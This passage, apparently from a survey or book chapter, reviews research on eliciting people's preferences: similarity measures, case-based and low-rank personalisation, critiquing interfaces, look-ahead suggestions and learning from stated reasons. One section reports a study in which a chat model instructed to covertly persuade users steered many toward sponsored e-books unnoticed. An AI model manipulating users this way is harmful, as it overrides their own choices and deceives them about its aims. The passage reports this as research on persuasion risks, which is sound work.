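Learning a similarity measure from people takes hundreds of questions, while a language model can supply one without asking people anything. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested how much is lost if the model's measure differs from people's. They call the agreement between the two representational alignment. To measure it, they rank all pairs of items from least to most alike, once by people's judgments and once by the model's, and correlate the two rankings. A score of 1 means the rankings are identical.

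Wynn and colleagues wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Pick up illegal items at the post office", and had people rate how moral each one was, from 0 to 100. They also collected scores for how similar the actions were from people, 16 text-embedding models and four GPT models. A simple learning program then used one model's similarity scores at a time. In each of 1,000 rounds, it chose one of ten actions and received roughly the human moral rating as its reward. They trained the program on 25 of the actions and tested it on the other 25.

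The program estimates the value of an untried action from its similarity to others. The simplest way to do this is to average the known ratings, weighted by similarity. Suppose the student rates o4 at 8 out of 10 and o3 at 2, and the program has to guess her rating of o7. If o7 has a similarity of 0.9 to o4 and 0.3 to o3, the estimate is (0.9 × 8 + 0.3 × 2) ÷ 1.2 = 6.5. If another model swaps the two similarities, the same ratings give 3.5, and the program would not offer her o7.

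When the similarities were more human-like, the program earned a higher average reward, took fewer actions that people had rated below 50, and did better on actions it hadn't seen. Wynn and colleagues repeated the experiment for ten kinds of judgement, including honesty and fairness, and found similar results. The exception was judging how difficult an action is, where more human-like similarities had no significant effect on how well the program did on unseen actions. They suspect this is because an action's difficulty depends too much on who is doing it.

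They also ran a control task in which the reward was just the number of characters in the description. A similarity measure based on length worked best for that, ahead of human-like similarities, but it was useless for learning human values. Human similarity judgments therefore aren't better in general. They help when the thing to be learned depends on what people notice.

A bad similarity measure can also be worse than none. Wynn and colleagues corrupted the similarities to varying degrees in more than 2,300 simulated runs, and past a certain point the program did worse than one that ignored similarity and learned about every action separately. A designer who uses an off-the-shelf measure should probably check it against a few human judgements first. The study used ratings averaged over people in the United States, so it doesn't show whether a measure fitted to one person would help where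 she differs from everyone else.

### The person with the closest ranking

Measuring similarity between people raises the same problem of choosing a distance. In *Toward Case-Based Preference Elicitation*, which first appeared in 1998, Ha and Haddawy (2013) proposed storing the preferences of earlier users. The system asks a new user for a few preferences, finds the stored user whose ranking is closest, and uses that ranking to fill the gaps. The new user is spared most of the questions. Ha and Haddawy point out that nobody would use a system for choosing a film if answering its questions took as long as watching one.

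They define the distance between two people as the share of pairs that they rank differently:

distance = number of pairs ranked differently ÷ (n(n − 1) ÷ 2)

for n options. If one person is indifferent between two options and the other isn't, that pair counts as a difference.

In their example, three people choose between a basketball game, a film and a blues pub. Xaviera likes the pub best, then the film, then the game. Yvette likes the game best, then the pub, then the film. Both prefer the pub to the film, but they disagree on the other two pairs, so the distance between them is 2/3. Zelda likes the game best, then the film, then the pub, which reverses Xaviera's order, so the distance between those two is 1. Spearman's footrule, an older measure, adds up how far each option moves between two lists, and it puts Yvette and Zelda equally far from Xaviera. That seems wrong, since Yvette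 agrees with Xaviera on one pair and Zelda agrees with her on none.

Suppose the housing service has three former users, whose wants match H1 (unfurnished), H2 (near) and H3 (both). The seven flats make 21 pairs. The H1 and H3 users disagree on 5 of these pairs, so the distance between them is 5/21, or about 0.24. The H2 and H3 users disagree on 7 pairs, and the H1 and H2 users disagree on 12.

A new student hasn't ranked all seven flats, so her distance from anyone is uncertain. Ha and Haddawy average the distances over every complete ranking that fits what she has said so far. Here are the results for two answers she might give.

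| What she has said | H1 user | H2 user | H3 user |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 is better than o6 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| o7 is also better than o3 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.40 |

After the first answer, the H1 user is the closest match, and after the second it's the H3 user. Bayes' rule gave the same order for the same answers, but separated the hypotheses much more sharply. One comparison brought H2 down to 1%, whereas here the H2 user is only a little further away than the others. The gap is small because the average includes all the pairs she hasn't mentioned, which dilute the few she has.

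The system can now fill in a comparison she has never made. The H3 user preferred o6 to o1, so the system assumes that she would too. If she says otherwise, it can change that part of the borrowed ranking and keep the rest. Ha and Haddawy prefer this to a related method by Chajewska and others, which rules out any stored preferences that conflict with an answer. Hardly anyone matches a stored user exactly, so under that method the result depends on which question comes first.

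Averaging over complete rankings quickly becomes impractical as the number of options grows. Seven flats have 5,040 possible orders, and 50 films have more than anyone could list, so in practice the system draws a random sample. The distance also gives every pair equal weight, although few people care how a system orders the two flats they like least. Ha and Haddawy suggest comparing only the top of each list, which is also faster.

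They tried the method on ten graduate students who had ranked 50 films. They picked one student and replayed her answers step by step. The set of closest matches shrank until only rankings equivalent to hers were left. This confirms the arithmetic, but her ranking was among the stored ones, so the trial couldn't show what happens with someone new.

### A film adviser

Nguyen and Haddawy (2013), in *The Decision-Theoretic Interactive Video Advisor*, ran a better test with DIVA, a film adviser they built soon after the 1998 paper. A new user sorts some films into liked, average and disliked, with at least five or so in each group. DIVA ranks every liked film above every average one, and every average one above every disliked one. It then finds the stored user whose preferences are closest to hers and uses them to fill in the rest of her ranking, without overturning anything she has said. If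 she feels like watching, say, a crime film tonight, DIVA filters the list but doesn't change her stored preferences.

The stored preferences came from 500 people in a public database of film ratings. Nguyen and Haddawy removed ten of these people and treated them as new users. They gave DIVA the films each new user had rated average or bad, plus three the user had liked, and tested how well it found the rest of the liked films. They compared DIVA with the method of GroupLens, an early recommender that predicts a person's ratings from those of people whose ratings correlate with hers.

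| | Recommended films the user had liked (precision) | Liked films that the list included (recall) |
|---|---|---|
| DIVA | 86% | 40% |
| GroupLens method | 65% | 35% |

The figures for DIVA are from the best of nine settings, but even the worst reached 80% and 38%. There were only ten test users, so the exact size of the lead doesn't mean much, but there is good reason to expect some lead. GroupLens computes its correlation only over films that both people have rated, so two people with just one such film can come out as perfectly similar if they agree about it. DIVA doesn't count two people as close until they agree on a reasonable number of films.

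### Placing a new person among many others

Copying one neighbour wastes most of what the other 499 people could contribute. Current methods use all of them. They assume that everyone's reward function is a mixture of a few base functions φ₁, φ₂ and so on, which are the same for everybody:

reward for person i = λ₁φ₁ + λ₂φ₂ + … + λⱼφⱼ

Only the weights λ are specific to the person. The scores under H1, H2 and H3 have this form, with rent, being unfurnished and being near as the three base functions. If 1,000 students had wants of this kind, all 7,000 of their scores for the seven flats could be computed from three numbers per student and three per flat. Mathematicians call a table with this property low-rank, which gives some of these methods their name.

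When the options are chatbot answers instead of flats, nobody knows the base functions in advance. The system learns them, along with each person's weights, from many people's comparisons. For a new person, it keeps the base functions fixed and estimates only her weights. This is a small logistic regression, so a few comparisons from her can be enough.

The system in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) also chooses its questions. After each answer, it generates the pair of texts for which its prediction is most uncertain. It did as well with 15 questions chosen this way as with more than 40 random ones. In simulations, five answers from a new user were enough to beat a single reward model shared by all users, and using more than six base functions made little difference.

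They then tested it on 28 volunteers. Each made 15 comparisons from which the system learned, and 15 more between GPT-4o's normal answer and a personalised version. The volunteers preferred the personalised version 67% of the time (confidence interval 57% to 77%). It's encouraging that the base functions were of any use to real people, since they came entirely from simulated users with preferences such as short or formal answers.

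*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same model and measures how often it correctly predicts which of two texts a new user prefers.

| New users | Answers from each | One reward model for everyone | Low-rank model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 simulated users with very diverse tastes | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| 20 people judging summaries | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| 643 people from 75 countries rating chatbots (PRISM) | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

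(The 75 countries are those of the whole PRISM dataset, and these users are roughly half of its participants.) The number of answers a system needs therefore ranges from about four to 50, and more answers don't guarantee a bigger gain. People who judge summaries for a living may not differ much in what they want, which would leave little for personalisation to add.

Writing down what they want may not serve people as well as making a few comparisons. The PRISM participants had each written instructions telling a chatbot how to behave. Using simulated versions of the participants, Shenfeld and colleagues compared answers that followed those instructions with answers from their own method. Answers that followed the instructions beat unpersonalised answers 61.9% of the time. Answers from the method beat them 76.7% of the time with five comparisons and 80.2% with ten. A language model judged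 the answers, so the test needs repeating with the people themselves, but the result is consistent with the omissions that Bond and colleagues found.

Collecting the data in the first place also involves a choice, between asking a few people many questions and asking many people a few. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, derive a bound on the gap between how well a model does on its training data and how well it does for people in general. With m people and n answers from each, and for large m, the gap grows in proportion to

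√((variation within people ÷ n + variation between people) ÷ m)

More answers from the same people reduce only the first term. Suppose both kinds of variation equal 1 and there is money for 1,000 answers. The bound is 0.32 with 10 people giving 100 answers each, and 0.045 with 1,000 people giving one answer each. It is lowest when as many people as possible are asked, but one answer may not be enough to learn any particular person's weights.

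With few answers, those weights remain uncertain, and a single best estimate leaves out that uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticizes both of the factorization methods above for this, and for estimating each person's weights in isolation. For example, after the student has picked o3 over o6, H1 is only somewhat more probable than H3. A system that keeps only H1 would recommend o3 as readily as o4, although o4 is better under H3 and no worse under H1.

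### People with unusual wants

All of these methods fill gaps with what other people wanted, which is a poor guide for someone who wants something else. For example, the student who cares only about rent has picked o3 over both o6 and o7. The closest of the three former users is the H1 user, who ranked o1 fifth, so the system puts o1, her favourite, near the bottom. If she says that o1 is better than o3, the system will move o1 up but leave o2 where the H1 user had it, although she prefers o2 to everything except o1. She therefore has to correct the borrowed ranking one pair at a time.

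Using everyone's data doesn't remove the problem. Suppose 95 students care about rent and distance, and five care about being allowed to play the trumpet. A system that compresses their tastes into a few dimensions can ignore the trumpet with little loss of average accuracy. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) proves a version of this for recommender systems. If the minority's tastes have nothing in common with the majority's, and the system compresses tastes by a specific amount, every majority user gets the item she likes best while minority users get popular items they don't like. These conditions are extreme, but milder versions must be common.

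In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in personalized reward models. The table shows the share of comparisons each model predicted correctly on two benchmarks, for people with rare preferences and for people with common ones.

| Method | PersonalLLM, rare | PersonalLLM, common | DSP, rare | DSP, common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
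| GPO | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| VPL | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| P-RLHF | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Extra weight on rare preferences | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

Of the personalisation methods GPO, VPL and P-RLHF, two did no better than chance, or much worse, for people with rare preferences. An accuracy of 34% means the model usually predicted the opposite of what the person wanted. These failures barely show in overall accuracy, because most people in the data have common preferences.

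The obvious remedy, giving rare preferences more weight in training, helps the minority a lot, but on DSP it lowered the majority's score by about two points. Zhao and colleagues' method, PAFO, trains a separate specialist model for each group and then trains one model to reproduce the specialists' judgements. That model doesn't need to know which group a new user belongs to. It had the best results for the minority on both benchmarks, and the majority's results stayed about the same or improved slightly, though a 16-point gap between majority and minority remains on PersonalLLM.

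PAFO needs the groups during training, so someone must have already identified trumpet players as a group. A student whose wish nobody shares has no group and no specialist. Learned base functions don't help her either if none of them relates to noise. She would have to mention the trumpet herself, and the system would need a way to add a feature it had never used.

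## How do reactions to shown examples bring out further preferences?

A student who plays the trumpet may not think of thin walls when she fills in a form about what she wants, but an advert for a flat next to a nursery could well remind her. Example critiquing takes advantage of this. The system shows a few real options, the student says what is wrong with them, and the system uses her critiques to choose what to show next. According to *Critiquing-based Modeling of Subjective Preferences* (2021), the first recommender to work this way was FindMe, a family of prototypes from the 1990s. It let people ask for something like the restaurant or flat on the screen, but cheaper or closer.

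### With and without a memory

FindMe kept no list of earlier critiques. Tools like it look among the options that satisfy the latest critique for the one most similar to the current option. Viappiani and colleagues use their seven flats to show how this can go wrong. The student has asked for a low rent, so both kinds of tool start with o1.

| What she says | Shown next without a memory | Shown next with a memory |
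|---|---|---|
| "Unfurnished" | o3 | o3 |
| "At most 10 minutes away" | o7 | o4 |
| "Cheaper" | o3 | (she has already found her flat) |

After the second critique, the tool without a memory could have shown her o4, which is unfurnished, five minutes away and no more expensive than o3. It shows o7 instead because o7, like o3, is an apartment. By the equally weighted distance measure used to find a replacement for o6, o7 is 0.73 from o3 and o4 is 1.30 from it. She doesn't care about the type of flat, but the measure counts it. When she objects to the rent of o7, the most similar cheaper flat is o3 again, which she has already turned down for being too far away. She could keep repeating these two critiques and never see o4.

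A tool with a memory adds each critique to the preference model as a soft constraint, which lowers the score of any option that violates it but doesn't rule that option out. After the critique "unfurnished", o3 and o4 tie at 600 francs, and the tool happens to show o3. Once she adds the ten-minute limit, o4 ranks first.

This works if the weights are roughly right. People can't state weights precisely, so it helps to show the student several of the best matches and let her correct small errors by choosing among them. Viappiani and colleagues report from earlier work that, if the errors are bounded, the chance that her favourite is among the flats shown doesn't depend on the size of the catalogue, but falls quickly as she states more preferences. They therefore suggest using a preference model to reduce thousands of options to about 20, then letting her move among those with critiques like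 "this one but cheaper", which the system doesn't need to remember.

A memory doesn't help with a critique about something the system has no feature for, such as the trumpet. In *Coactive Critiquing*, Teso, Dragone and Passerini (2016) let the critique add the missing feature. Their learner proposes an option, the user improves it a little, and the learner adjusts its weights. Sometimes it also prompts her to say what was wrong with the proposal, and her answer becomes a new feature in the model. They prove an upper bound on the average regret, which is how far the proposals fall short of the best available option. The system would still have little data for the trumpet player, since few adverts mention wall thickness.

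### Means objectives

Critiquing lets the student choose what to talk about. Asking her directly about housing type can instead produce the means objective described earlier, where she says "apartment" because she wants "unfurnished". That answer does more damage than it might seem to. Suppose the system gives apartments 5 points, the same weight as a real need, and she then states everything she wants.

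| What the model contains | Top-ranked flat | Its score | Score of o4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low rent, apartment | o3 | −1 | −6 |
| The same, and within 10 minutes | o7 | 2 | −1 |
| The same, and unfurnished | o7 | 7 | 4 |

Even with all her real preferences in the model, o7 scores three points higher than o4, and she would pay 200 francs a month more for a type of flat she doesn't care about. More information can't fix this unless she also withdraws the answer "apartment", which she has no obvious reason to do. Her guess was a good one, since all three apartments on the list are unfurnished, but she didn't know that one of the studios was too.

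Viappiani and colleagues conclude that a tool should accept preferences about any feature, in any order, and make them easy to remove. That seems right, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. They also give the example of a buyer who asks for a manufacturer with a good reputation because the tool can't record a wish for quality. Letting her choose which features to talk about doesn't help if the one she needs is missing. And a student who believes that only apartments come unfurnished might well volunteer "apartment" unprompted.

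### What the best matches hide

People can only react to the examples they see. Viappiani and colleagues describe someone who wants a cheap notebook computer and is shown only machines that weigh about 3 kg. She compares them with each other, never thinks to ask for a lighter one, and settles for a worse computer than she could have had. The researchers attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to judge options against whatever reference point is at hand. The student who has mentioned only rent has the same problem. Her two best matches, o1 and o2, are both furnished rooms at least 17 minutes away, so she can't tell from them that an unfurnished studio five minutes away costs 600 francs.

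One remedy is to add suggestions, which are options the system includes to prompt new preferences. ATA, an early travel planner, suggested extremes, such as the first and last flights of the day. Among the flats, o6 is the extreme for distance. But it costs 300 francs more than o1 and is furnished, so she gets the impression that living nearby is expensive. Extremes also take up a lot of space, because each feature needs two of them.

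Other systems suggested options as different as possible from the best match. Here that is o5, an unfurnished apartment 32 minutes away for 650 francs. It differs from o1 on every feature, but it is a poor way to show her the appeal of any of them, because o3 is a cheaper unfurnished apartment and o2 is cheaper and also 32 minutes away. Suggestions should vary in the features she hasn't mentioned while staying good on the ones she has.

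Viappiani and colleagues assume that people will make the effort to state another preference only if they expect it to change the result. A good suggestion is therefore an option that isn't yet the best but has a high chance of becoming the best if the person states one more preference. They call this the look-ahead principle.

"Best" has a weak meaning here, which is that no other option is at least as good on every stated preference and better on one of them. (Economists call such an option Pareto-optimal.) The advantage is that the system doesn't need to know the weights. For a flat o, with rent already stated, the chance of becoming best in this sense is

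p(o) = 1 − (1 − P × δ_type) × (1 − P × δ_distance) × (1 − P × δ_furnished)

P is the probability that she has an unstated preference about a feature, and it is set to 0.5 for all three features. δ is the probability that such a preference would put o ahead of every flat that currently ranks above it. For o4, those flats are o1 and o2, the two furnished rooms.

- **Type:** o4 is a studio and the others are rooms, and δ is 0.5.
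- **Distance:** She may want to live within some limit or beyond it, with equal probability, and the limit could lie anywhere in the 30-minute range. A wish to live within some limit between 5 and 17 minutes would favour o4 over both rooms, so δ is 1/2 × 12/30 = 0.20.
- **Furnishing:** Only o4 is unfurnished, and she is as likely to want that as the opposite, so δ is 0.5.

This gives p(o4) = 1 − 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.75 = 0.494. Only the distance differs for o3, which is 14 minutes away, so δ is 1/2 × 3/30 = 0.05 and p(o3) = 1 − 0.75 × 0.975 × 0.75 = 0.4516, which the paper prints as 0.451.

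| Flat | δ for type | δ for distance | δ for furnishing | Chance of becoming best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| o3 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.451 |
| o4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.494 |
| o5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o6 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.025 |
| o7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The system would suggest o4 first, which is the flat she wants. The extreme suggestion, o6, and the diverse one, o5, score almost nothing.

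Some of these numbers are debatable. With three types of flat, each equally likely to be her favourite, δ for type should be 1/3. That lowers the scores of o4 and o3 to 0.44 and 0.39, though o4 still comes first. o2 scores above zero only because she might want to live far from the university, which a designer could reasonably rule out. The zero for o7 shows a limitation of the formula, which accounts for only one further preference. o7 would be the best choice for someone with two, who needs both an apartment and a location within ten minutes.

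In simulations, the look-ahead principle did far better than its rivals. Viappiani and colleagues gave each of 100 simulated users nine preferences, one of them stated at the start, and let them search 200 randomly generated options. Random suggestions brought out 5% of the preferences, extremes 22%, diverse suggestions 54%, and look-ahead suggestions over 90%. The lead was smaller on a real list of student housing. More importantly, the simulated users were programmed to state a preference whenever doing so would make a suggested option the best one. The simulations therefore assumed the behaviour that the principle depends on, so only tests with real people could show whether it works.

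### The two FlatFinder studies

FlatFinder came in two versions that each put six flats on the screen. One showed the six best matches, and the other showed the three best matches and three look-ahead suggestions.

In the online study described earlier, suggestions led users to add more preferences, an average of 1.46 compared with 0.64 without suggestions (p = 0.002). We can't tell from the logs whether these users ended up with better flats.

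Viappiani and colleagues ran a supervised study with 40 students, using a switching test to measure accuracy. Each student searched with one version and then the other. She then looked through all 100 flats in detail and named the one she liked best. A version counted as accurate for her if she had chosen that same flat when using it.

| Order | Accuracy with the first version | Accuracy with the second version |
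|---|---|---|
| Without suggestions, then with them | 45% | 80% |
| With suggestions, then without them | 72% | 67% |

Practice alone can't explain the rise from 45% to 80%, because the other group had just as much practice and didn't improve. The small fall in that group doesn't suggest much harm. Ten of its students changed their minds when they lost the suggestions, but six of them said the new flat was only as good as the old one. The first attempts, 45% without suggestions and 72% with them, give the best comparison because nobody had practised yet, but with about 20 students in each group, a gap of that size could still be chance. The first search took no longer with suggestions than without them (7 minutes 39 seconds on average, against 8 minutes 9 seconds).

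It is less clear why the suggestions helped. They were meant to prompt people to state more preferences, so that a fuller preference model could find a better flat. There is some evidence for both steps. Students stated an average of 5.8 preferences with suggestions and 4.8 without. Among students who had missed their favourite the first time, 83% of those who then stated more preferences found it on the second attempt, compared with 45% of those who didn't. But when Viappiani and colleagues tested whether the extra preferences explained the gain in accuracy, the result was not significant (p = 0.14). They think suggestions also lead people to state better preferences. Some students may also have spotted their favourite among the suggestions.

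Suggestions may also steer people. The students chose flats averaging 570 francs in rent with suggestions and 532 francs without. Viappiani and colleagues take this as a sign of satisfaction, since people would pay more only for a flat they liked better. But when someone has asked for a low rent, look-ahead suggestions will usually be more expensive than the best matches, so seeing them could also have made higher rents seem normal. The switching test offers some reassurance because the students confirmed their choices after seeing every flat, but by then all of them had also seen the suggestions.

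### Critiquing in conversation

With a language model, the student can phrase a critique however she likes, without the designer having to provide a button for it. People don't seem to use this freedom much. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), 40 people shopped with Rufus, Amazon's conversational assistant, and needed only about two turns per task. Their messages mostly clarified a constraint or asked about alternatives.

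In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, Allu and Kagan (2026) tested whether conversation improves what people find. They asked 362 people to pick a New York event from a catalogue of about 4,000. Some had a simple search box and menus for date and event type, some had a chat with a language model, and some had both. One participant in 20 received either a ticket or money, depending on how much they had said the event was worth to them. This gave everyone a reason to search properly and value the event honestly.

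| | Menus | Chat | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the chosen event | $27.93 | $24.97 | $30.44 |
| Satisfaction with the event (out of 7) | 5.88 | 5.32 | 6.04 |
| Minutes spent searching | 2.75 | 3.57 | 2.91 |

In Allu and Kagan's study, people who chose events using chat took longer and were less satisfied than people who used menus or both tools. They also valued their events less than people with both tools did, but the difference from menus alone was not significant. Allu and Kagan had predicted that people would value their choices more with chat than with menus. Having both tools was no better than having menus alone. Chat did worst for people who were just browsing, while people looking for a particular artist or team did as well with chat as with the other tools.

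Their explanation resembles the story of the notebook computers. Without a menu, people asked for what they imagined was in the catalogue, and the chat returned the closest matches, so they saw little they hadn't already thought of. They also put their effort into writing requests and then often picked something near the top of the list. Replacing an older language model with either of two newer ones made no difference, but that is weak evidence about what better models can do, because all three received the same list of events and controlled only the wording of the reply. A model that could add its own suggestions to the list might do better.

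A system that shows examples would have to choose them with some care, because people need different kinds of help with different features. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater and questioned them about ten features, such as price, neckline and material. Participants could answer at once, or ask for examples or an explanation first. All 25 asked for help with at least one feature. They stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. These figures probably overstate the effect, because the study counted any answer that wasn't blank as a preference and had no comparison group that was asked again without help. Still, they suggest that examples can bring out preferences that a direct question can't.

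Saracay and colleagues then built simulated shoppers who form preferences in this way, and had five language models advise them on clothes, films and books. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it received every preference at the start. When the shoppers began with only a few preferences and had up to five turns of conversation, they chose the right item 27.6% of the time. The best result with conversation, for any model in any of the three areas, was 56%.

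The models showed plenty of examples but described them badly. They tended to repeat features the shopper had already mentioned, which doesn't help someone who doesn't know what else to ask for, and they rarely explained technical features. When Saracay and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 mini's item descriptions with complete ones, its success rate rose from 36% to 46%. That improvement is partly built into the simulation, where a shopper forms a preference as soon as a suitable message mentions the feature. A real person may not read through the three dozen features of an average garment, so a few well-chosen contrasts, which the look-ahead principle is meant to provide, would probably work better.

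*DimSteer* (2026) offers contrasts of this kind for writing. It finds ways a draft could vary, such as being warmer or more direct, and displays them as controls, so the user doesn't have to think of an instruction first. The idea is that people recognise a preference more easily than they recall it.

Much recent work on critiquing doesn't involve real users. Su and Pine (2025), in *REGEN*, had a language model write the critiques that might have led Amazon customers from one purchase to the next, and found that training on these critiques improves recommendations. *Search-Based Interaction For Conversation Recommendation via Generative Reward Model Based Simulated User* (2025) has a simulated user criticise the recommendations to reduce the burden on the real one. Such work can show that a system uses critiques well, but it can't show what would occur to a person who saw the options. Studies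 of real users are fairly scarce. A review by Berkovsky, Prasad and Kocaballi covers 23 of them from 2017 to 2025 and describes evaluation of user experience in conversational recommenders as limited.

### When the assistant argues for an option

A list of flats can steer people only through its selection and order, while a conversational assistant can also argue for a particular flat. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured the difference with 2,012 people who each chose an e-book to keep. The researchers picked a fifth of the catalogue at random as "sponsored", so these books were no better than the rest.

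| How the sponsored books appeared | People who chose one |
|---|---|
| Near the top of ordinary search results | 22.4% |
| First in a chat, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| In a chat whose model had instructions to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% |
| In a chat whose model had instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

The difference between the first two rows is not significant, so position alone had little effect. This makes it less likely that FlatFinder's suggestions, which came without sales talk, strongly steered the students. Persuasion nearly tripled the share, and most people didn't notice it. When Salvi and colleagues later told participants which books were sponsored, the share who preferred their book to a dollar in cash fell by only about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion.

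An assistant can affect what people choose without pushing very hard. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) reports two experiments with 529 people in total. Only stating that a product was sustainable made no difference to what people chose, but describing the good it would do, or saying that other people choose such products, roughly doubled the odds that they picked it.

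A system that learns preferences may treat whatever a person accepts as evidence of what she wants. In *User Experience with LLM-powered Conversational Recommendation Systems* (2025), people who used a music recommender said its comments helped them understand their own taste and give more precise feedback. But its analysis of their taste was sometimes so persuasive that they adopted it as their own. If a housing assistant tells a student that she seems to value a quiet street, and she agrees, the system can't tell whether she already valued one or was persuaded by the suggestion.

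## What does a stated reason add to a choice?

When the student picks o4 over o1, the system learns almost nothing about why. o4 is unfurnished and five minutes from the university, and o1 is neither. The choice has a probability of at least 0.95 under all three hypotheses, so the probability of each hypothesis stays at about one third.

Suppose she adds, "I can walk to class." To use the remark, the system needs an estimate of how likely she would be to make it under each hypothesis. That might be 0.1 under H1, where a short walk is only a bonus, and 0.8 under H2, where it is what she needs. Under H3 it might be 0.4, because she has two reasons and could just as well have mentioned the other one. For H1, Bayes' rule gives

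(1/3 × 0.1) ÷ (1/3 × 0.1 + 1/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4) = 0.08

and the same calculation gives 0.62 for H2 and 0.31 for H3.

A second student justifies her choices with whatever sounds sensible. She would make the same remark with a probability of 0.3 under H1, 0.4 under H2 and 0.35 under H3. The posterior probabilities are then 0.29, 0.38 and 0.33, all close to one third. The first student is eight times as likely to make the remark under H2 as under H1, but the second is only 1.3 times as likely. A stated reason is more informative when it depends more closely on what the person needs.

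Another comparison could also have separated the hypotheses, as when picking o3 over o6 nearly ruled out H2. But the system would have had to find a suitable pair and ask her about it, whereas the remark lets the system learn more from a choice she has already made.

### Asking which feature decided it

The probabilities above are guesses. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, derive such probabilities from the reward function instead. Their system shows a person two ways a car could drive, asks which she prefers, and then asks which feature was most responsible for her preference. For each feature, the system multiplies the weight by the difference between the two options. If s is the size of the result, then

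P(she names feature f) = e^(β × s for f) ÷ (sum of e^(β × s) over all features)

The number β measures how reliably she names the feature that made the biggest difference. If β is zero, she names features at random and her answers carry no information.

Rent makes a 2-point difference between o4 and o1, and each need she has makes a 5-point difference. With β at 0.5, her three possible answers have these probabilities.

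| | Rent | Unfurnished | Near |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| H2 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| H3 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The last column is close to the 0.1, 0.8 and 0.4 assumed earlier. The rent column looks odd, because o4 is the more expensive flat and its rent can't be why she chose it. Basu and colleagues mention that a model could exclude such answers, but they allow them so that someone can name the right feature even if she got the comparison wrong.

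They first tried this on simulated people with seven driving features, such as speed and distance from other cars. For the same number of questions, up to 40, the system came closer to the true weights when it also asked about features. This held when the simulated people made mistakes. Even when they named features almost at random, the system did roughly as well as with comparisons alone. This suggests that careless answers do little harm, but a consistent bias could still mislead the system because it wouldn't cancel out as random errors tend to.

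Allowing people to say "I don't know" also helped. For one set of true weights, the probability the system assigned to nearby weights rose from 0.6 to 0.8. Surprisingly, it fell to 0.23 when the system accounted for the possibility of that answer. The researchers suspect that accounting for it interfered with how the system chose its questions.

In a small pilot study, people's comparisons also became more reliable when they were accompanied by a feature question. Thinking about features may have helped, but the system had also picked pairs that differed in only a few features, which are easier to judge. Ten students then trained one simulated car with 20 comparisons and another with 20 comparisons plus feature questions. When they saw both cars drive in ten new situations, they chose the second car's driving 74% of the time. Some improvement was expected because the second car was trained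 on up to twice as many answers.

### Preferences about each feature

A person who names only the most important feature leaves out the rest, so Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, ask about every feature separately. Participants compare two mushrooms and say whether they prefer the colour of A or B, the size of A or B, and so on. The system treats each answer as a separate comparison and gives these answers as much weight in training as the choices between whole mushrooms.

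The student would say that she prefers the location of o4 and the rent of o1, which is much more informative than just answering "o4". Learning from this reason means assuming that how much she likes a flat depends on how much she likes each of its features. Peng, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail. For example, someone may prefer a football to a basketball but have no views on the colour, size or bounciness of balls.

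They also ask people to describe which features mattered, and assume the others were irrelevant to that choice. The system then swaps the values of the unmentioned features between the two options and adds the result to the training data with the same answer. If the student mentions only her walk, the system will assume that she would also prefer a furnished o4 to an unfurnished o1. Under H2, the probability that she would is 0.95. Under H3, it is only 0.12, because the unfurnished room would be 200 francs cheaper and just as good on her other need. A student who has two needs but mentions only one would therefore train the system on an answer she probably wouldn't give. The section on unsaid context discusses when silence about a feature can count as indifference.

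In simulations with perfectly accurate reasons, the full method learned fastest, and its lead was largest when only one of the six mushroom features mattered. Peng, Sun and colleagues then recruited 36 people, 12 for each type of question. People who compared every feature took longer and had more difficulty than people who only compared mushrooms. People who compared every feature and also described their reasons had the most to do but reported no such difficulty. Groups of 12 are probably too small to establish how much effort these questions take.

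A more serious problem is that the researchers gave the participants their preferences, in the form of a scoring rule, and trained them to calculate how tasty each mushroom was. The participants therefore knew exactly why one mushroom was better than another. The method also beat plain comparisons in a second test, which used descriptions of flights that people had written in their own words, but those people were describing randomly generated preferences. Neither test can show how well people explain tastes that nobody has spelled out for them.

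### Reasons in a person's own words

Both methods need a list of features that people can understand, and a robot that sees only camera images has no such list. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, use the wording of the reason to find the relevant feature. They aim to prevent causal misidentification, the error behind the theory that the student likes expensive flats. If a person always prefers the robot to pick up a large red box over a small blue one, a reward model could learn to reward picking up red objects. The remark "because it picks up the large box" should prevent this.

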